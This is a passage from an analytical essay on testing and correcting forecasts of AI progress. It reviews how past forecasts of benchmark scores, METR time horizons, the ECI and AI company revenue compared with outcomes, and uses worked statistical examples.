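Fit to past data is an even worse guide. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* had so few models that it judged its curves by their error on the same data used to fit them. Its curves level off, while METR's exponential keeps rising. A small difference in past error is little reason to prefer either forecast, so a forecaster should normally keep both and make the interval wide enough to include them.

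Selecting the best forecaster has the same weakness. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a period has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance. A calibrated forecaster who can't see the coin says 50% for every event, while a gambler always says 2/3. With enough events, the gambler scores better if the coin sets the chance at 2/3, which happens half the time. With four periods and a new coin toss for each, the gambler beats the calibrated forecaster only by being right in all four, which has a 1 in 16 chance. In AI forecasting, a change in the pace of progress could have the same effect as the coin toss. Backtests should therefore cover periods with different surprises, not just add more questions about the same one.

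### Testing the joint forecast

A forecaster can state how the errors should be correlated by supplying a simulation that draws shared inputs, such as the doubling time, once per run for all cases. The analyst can then test the forecasts by running the simulation 10,000 times, counting the hits in each run, and finding how often there are as few as were actually observed. The analyst can also use the simulation to test the average error or the number of milestones that arrive early. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, all five of a forecaster's milestones should come before their forecast medians in one run out of six, so this result would be weak evidence of bias.

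If the forecaster gave only separate intervals, the analyst has to assume a correlation. The analyst should repeat the test with several correlations and report whether the conclusion changes.

A forecaster could excuse a bad year under this test by claiming afterward that all the errors were highly correlated. The forecaster therefore needs to state the correlations in advance, and the analyst should score them too. Suppose two forecasters each give two milestones a 50% chance of arriving this year. One treats them as independent, with a 25% chance for each of the four combinations. The other gives 40% to both arriving, 40% to neither, and 10% to each milestone arriving alone. Their scores on the separate milestones are identical. If both milestones arrive, the second forecaster has the better joint logarithmic score, −0.92 against −1.39. If only one arrives, the second forecaster has the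 worse score, −2.30 against −1.39.

No single check of joint calibration is best. *Forecasting* explains that combinations of several outcomes have no unique order from low to high, and that joint forecasts can be miscalibrated in many ways. The analyst should choose a summary that matters for the decision, such as the number of dangerous capabilities that arrive early.

### Checking after every new result

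Forecasters rarely wait for a fixed date to test calibration. They test again whenever a new model surprises them, and with ordinary tests, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) solves this with e-values, which work like the winnings from a bet against the forecaster.

Suppose a sceptic thinks that a forecaster's 80% intervals contain only 50% of outcomes. The sceptic starts with a total of 1 unit and multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 after every hit and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 after every miss. If the forecaster is calibrated, the expected multiplier is 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

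If each of twenty forecasts is made after the previous one resolves, ten hits and ten misses turn 1 unit into 87. If all twenty resolve on the same day, the analyst can't safely take the product of their multipliers, but can take the average, which is valid whatever the correlation. That average is only 1.56, so it would take seven such years, with their averages multiplied together, to pass 20.

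Overlapping forecasts also need a higher threshold. For year-ahead forecasts made every quarter, one version of the method raises the threshold from 20 to about 75.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used e-values to test models that predict inflation. The models failed mainly in particular episodes, and some of the more complex ones were badly overconfident at turning points, such as the 2008 financial crisis for US inflation and the jump in euro-area prices after the pandemic. Tests on the whole period often missed such failures, partly because forecasts that are too low for a while and then too high can look calibrated overall.

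### Correcting later forecasts

When past forecasts have missed in the same direction, a forecaster can recalibrate later ones. But it is hard to tell how much of the miss came from a lasting bias and how much came from an error shared by one year's forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster predicted that each of eight benchmark scores would rise by 10 points in a year, and they rose by 16 on average. Each forecast had a stated standard error of 8 points, and the errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The eight outcomes are then worth 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones, so the standard error of the average miss is 8/√1.8, or 6 points. The average miss was also 6 points, which is one standard error.

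The forecaster should therefore apply only part of the correction. If lasting biases among similar forecasters have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 6 points, the share to apply is

6² / (6² + 8²/1.8) = 0.5

The next forecasts go up by 3 points instead of 6. Treating the eight outcomes as independent would have raised the forecasts by 4.9 points, which is 0.82 of the full 6.

The intervals need to widen because the bias is still uncertain. The remaining variance of the bias is 18, and adding it to the original variance of 64 gives a standard error of 9.1 points. The 80% interval widens from 10.3 to 11.6 points on either side of the forecast. This result depends heavily on the assumed spread of lasting biases, which so few outcomes can't determine.

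With plenty of recent outcomes, an analyst can set a forecast interval's width directly from past errors. The simplest form of this method, split conformal prediction, makes an 80% interval just wide enough to have covered about 80% of earlier outcomes. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested it on forecasts of AI agents' scores up to 72 hours ahead. Coverage stayed between 79 and 83%, while intervals from a conventional formula covered 94% of outcomes at one hour and 78% at 72 hours.

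Yearly forecasts produce far fewer past errors. The method needs at least four for an 80% interval and 19 for a 95% interval, and it assumes the next error will resemble the earlier ones. That assumption fails when the pace of progress changes, and so does the simple shift. The table continues the example into a second year, with forecasts that start from the latest scores.

| Actual rise in the second year | No correction (forecast: 10) | Half correction (forecast: 13) | Full correction (forecast: 16) |
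|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points: same pace | 6 too low | 3 too low | Exact |
| 8 points: slower | 2 too high | 5 too high | 8 too high |
| 22 points: faster again | 12 too low | 9 too low | 6 too low |

If progress slows to 8 points, the full correction makes a small error larger than the miss it was meant to fix. The half correction also overshoots, but by less. If progress speeds up again, both corrections help but are too small.

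This could easily happen with AI benchmarks. Ho and colleagues warn that the capability trend may already have changed, and their estimate of its pace is twice as high after April 2024 as before. A forecast based on the earlier pace would have been about 0.34 units too low after a year at the later pace. Adding 0.34 units to the next year's forecast would be right only if the later pace lasted.

A correction for speed also has to grow with the forecast's length. If scores rise by 16 points a year instead of 10, a one-year forecast needs 6 extra points and a two-year forecast needs 12. If the forecaster has already switched to the faster trend, adding even the 3-point shift would count the same evidence twice and raise the one-year forecast from 16 to 19.

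## How past forecasts of AI benchmarks turned out

A forecaster who wants to correct for past bias needs a record of past errors. For AI benchmarks, that record is short and comes mostly from a few forecasting exercises since 2019.

### The first forecasts

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt discussed forecasts he had commissioned through Hypermind, a crowd forecasting platform. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics contest problems, the best AI scored 6.9% at the time, and the forecasters' median forecast for 2025 was 52%. A Google model scored 50.3% in 2022, about three years early. On MMLU, the forecasters expected about 57% by mid-2022, and the best score by then was 68%.

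Steinhardt says in *AI forecasting two years in* that the true results lay in the far right tail of the forecast distributions. Hypermind's website restricted the ranges people could enter, which may explain some of the overconfidence but not why the medians were too low. Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had also expected slower progress, though that evidence is anecdotal.

The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, through a tournament with cash prizes. Its 111 questions had horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. The outcomes were spread about evenly across the forecasts' percentiles, so the forecasts had no clear overall bias.

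The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. These errors cancelled out when the analyst pooled the questions.

The difference between benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically significant, but the tests treated the questions as independent. Some of the questions on other subjects had little to do with AI capabilities. One used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers over six months depends partly on conference deadlines.

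The forecasts were only a little better than spreading the probability evenly over each question's range, which would score 0 on Metaculus's logarithmic scale. The tournament's average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Scores were no higher on questions with more forecasters. Each question already had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and if they shared most of their error, adding more would not have helped.

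When the forecasts were too optimistic, they usually missed by a wide margin. Outcomes fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, outcomes should fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a project that follows AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. Most had heard of the survey on X or through the AI Digest's newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were probably more bullish about AI than almost any other group.

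| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

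OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, so the organisers later updated three of the starting scores.

For the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the outcomes. The only mistake in the order was putting SWE-Bench Verified above Cybench. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because 4 of the 24 possible orders do at least as well, giving a random guess a 1 in 6 chance of matching or beating this result.

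Ranking the benchmarks by their scores when the survey opened gives the same order as the forecasts, so the forecasters showed no skill at ranking beyond what anyone could read off the existing scores. They succeeded in predicting the overall level of the scores. They expected an average rise of 33 points from the original starting scores, and the actual average rise was 40.

How well the forecasters appear to have predicted which benchmarks would improve most depends on the starting scores used. The rank correlation between forecast and actual rises is 0 with the original scores and 0.8 with the updated ones. With only four benchmarks, changing two scores is enough to produce this difference.

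The forecasts were too low by an average of 6.6 points. If the four errors were independent, a 95% interval for the bias would run from 13 points too high to 26 points too low. Any shared error would widen the interval. Most of the shortfall comes from Cybench, and without it the average is 2.1 points.

Epoch AI suggests two reasons why forecasts for Cybench were too low. Some forecasters thought the benchmark looked hard and didn't extrapolate its trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-Bench Verified, forecasters expected companies to train hard for a benchmark they liked to advertise, and the forecasts were too high. Beliefs about what companies will report or train for can therefore make forecasts too low on one benchmark and too high on another, even if overall AI progress is as expected.

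The FrontierMath forecast was very close to the result because it combined two groups of forecasts that erred in opposite directions. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the result, and the median made after o3 was about 10% above it. The starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was about 19%.

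The other outcomes have problems too. Epoch AI originally recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised the score to 72.6%, which increased the average shortfall from 5.0 points to 6.6. OSWorld's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench score was for Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have done better.

Some participants also gave 80% intervals. The share that contained the outcome ranged from 70 to 87% across the five benchmarks and was 81% overall. This is close to the ideal 80%, but the 684 intervals concerned only five outcomes. If Cybench's best score had been 65%, many more people's intervals would have contained it, even though their forecasts would have been the same.

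### Forecasts from formulas

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways to extrapolate benchmark scores. The input was either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two methods predicted the score directly from that input with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability, then used that measure to predict the score.

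One of these general measures was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

The backtest divided 38 models into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) for the best models, in percentage points.

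| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method for their real forecasts because release dates and Elo ratings were public for almost all leading models. They published the forecasts in early 2025, so comparing them with the outcomes is a fairer test than the backtest. Their forecasts for January 2026 can also be compared with the survey's forecasts for the end of 2025.

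| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The two percentage forecasts are for agents with the best available scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast 54% and 55% for agents with a simple scaffold, but these lower forecasts aren't the right comparison because the recorded outcomes are the best reported scores. The researchers had no equivalent high forecast for RE-Bench and warned that 0.73 might be too low.

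The formula did slightly better than the survey on two benchmarks and much worse on the third. Both were wrong in the same direction on all three. Averaging them would have barely reduced the error on SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench compared with using either alone.

The backtest was also a poor guide to the size of errors a year ahead, because some of its test periods lasted only two months. The chosen method's typical error in the backtest was 9.5 points, while the real forecasts missed by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 on Cybench.

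Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match the human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro had scored above that level by the end of 2025. The forecast was about a year late, but the interval contained the outcome because it was almost eight years wide.

A combined index may be easier to forecast than single benchmarks, because some of the surprises on individual benchmarks cancel out. In the backtest by Ho and colleagues, all the models that raised the record after the September 2024 cutoff were reasoning models, yet the forecast was only slightly too low. The trend therefore continued through a large change in how companies built AI. But this was one forecast from one starting date, and nobody had registered it in advance.

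### Forecasts for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. That looked too low after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. By March, Cotra expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

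For months, nobody could tell which forecast was closer, because METR's task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Faisal reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which included longer tasks, estimated the best models' time horizons at about a working week.

If that means 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the outcome so far is at the top of Cotra's 60% interval. The March revision is too high by a factor of at least 2.5, so its error so far, measured in doublings, is larger than that of the original forecast. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would take just under five months to grow from 40 hours to 100, reaching it well after the end of the year.

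However, neither forecast can be scored cleanly. Two weeks after Cotra made the first forecast, METR changed its task suite, which raised the estimate for the leading model by 11%. The November tasks were different again. In March, Cotra also doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the true horizon by December.

The choice of starting year for the trend would have changed the forecast more than Cotra's adjustment of a few hours to the long-run trend. In January, METR's estimated doubling time was 6.5 months for the trend starting in 2019, 4.3 months for the one starting in 2023 and 2.9 months for the one starting in 2024. At those rates, a five-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 18, 35 and 88 hours respectively. The 35-hour figure is closest to the November result, but in January there was no obvious reason to prefer the trend starting in 2023.

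Other forecasts based on the slower trend also predicted dates that were too late. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI calculated that models would manage week-long tasks sometime in 2027 if the time horizon kept doubling every six or seven months. *METR Time Horizons* used the faster recent pace of tenfold growth a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing power. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the November estimate, so the slowdown has not appeared yet.

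The ECI also rose faster than expected. In January the highest score was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra forecast 169 for the end of 2026, almost exactly what a straight-line extrapolation gives. GPT-6 Astra reached that score in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 exceeded it in November by five points, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate.

Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but call its score "just one data point". Epoch AI changed the statistics behind the index, but the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so it probably explains little of the gap.

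Cotra's forecasts without numbers are harder to score. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she reviewed ten of them five months early. She had predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided the prediction was clearly wrong, but she found the case more ambiguous when she looked closely.

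AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new AI Digest survey on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. People registered their answers in advance, so the results should soon provide a second test like the 2025 survey.

The other is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth survey wave, which included questions about METR's time horizon. The panel also repeated a question about long-term AI progress that it had first answered in summer 2025. Repeating a question shows how forecasters respond to news, but the accuracy of their forecasts can't be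 measured until the outcomes are known.

The Forecasting Research Institute revised its LEAP report after readers objected to how it had presented a question about what panellists would later conclude, according to the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A forecast that 30% of a panel will choose an answer is different from a 30% chance that the answer is right. If everyone is sure that the panel will split 30 to 70, the 30% doesn't measure how uncertain they are about the world.

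### Whether the errors share a direction

Forecasts of AI benchmarks have more often been too low than too high. That is true of the first MATH and MMLU forecasts, the Metaculus benchmark questions, the ECI backtest and Cotra's January forecasts. The forecasts for 2025 were more mixed. They were much too low on Cybench and OSWorld but too high on SWE-Bench Verified.

Some prominent expectations for 2025 were much too high. The *AI 2027* scenario put the best score on SWE-Bench Verified at 85% in August 2025. The actual figure was about 75%, according to *tdko's Shortform*, and it was still below 85% at the end of the year. The scenario's fastest-growing curve also reached a four-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025, but METR's figure for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was only 1 hour 10 minutes.

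Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for expecting a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and no model passed eight hours until Opus 4.6, about six months later.

A scenario can also be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. Mowshowitz says that the twofold speed-up METR found at Anthropic in 2026 came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Delaying every date in the scenario because of the disappointing scores of August 2025 would have made its date for the speed-up even less accurate.

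The underestimates are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they would be if they were independent. The ECI backtest, Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts and the AI Digest survey all covered the period in which reasoning models spread, so they are closer to one test than three. A rough count gives three separate surprises: the rapid gains on MATH and MMLU in 2022, reasoning models in 2024 and 2025, and the faster pace of 2026. If each surprise were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

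Forecasters may also be more likely to write about a forecast when AI overtakes it in two months than when it turns out roughly right, which would make underestimates look more common than they are. The surveys avoid this problem because the organisers publish the results of every question.

### Trend lines and judgement

The record doesn't show whether formulas or human judgement forecast better. The closest comparison, between Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts and the AI Digest survey, covers three benchmarks. The survey did better on RE-Bench, perhaps because its participants had better information. They could allow for reasoning models and better scaffolds, while the formula relied on scores from eight models that METR had tested without much effort to get their best performance.

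Judgement slightly improved Cotra's forecasts in January 2026 but has so far made those from March worse. On Cybench, extending the trend seems to have worked better than reasoning about how hard the benchmark looked. Forecasters also use trends when they exercise judgement, so judgement and trend extrapolation share many errors.

People's general views about AI have been a poor predictor of how well they forecast benchmarks. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than the rest. Their forecasts scored slightly worse on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

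### Benchmarks compared with real-world effects

Revenue was the largest surprise in the AI Digest survey. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Nearly half of this error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but its figure for OpenAI was from August 2024, and the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure, and the same growth from the correct one would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

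By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time, though three decisions by one company are a very small test.

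According to Epoch AI, the forecasters were right that AI would struggle to invent new biological threats, but they underestimated how much it could help people without expertise.

The intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time for benchmarks and 65% of the time for revenue and public concern. This is some evidence that benchmarks are easier to forecast than real-world effects, but it compares five benchmarks with only two real-world outcomes, and coverage was lower for Cybench (70%) than for public concern (73%).

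How large the errors look depends on the scale. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, which limits how large an error in percentage points can be. The 20-point error on Cybench, between 62% and 82%, is a factor of 2.8 in odds, while the error on revenue was a factor of 1.9.

Forecasts of real-world effects also erred in both directions. The Metaculus forecasters slightly overestimated economic indicators, while the AI Digest participants greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Naam finds that the time horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data at 80% success. A forecaster who concluded from the revenue figures that AI's practical effects always arrive faster than expected would make overestimates like the one in *AI 2027* larger.
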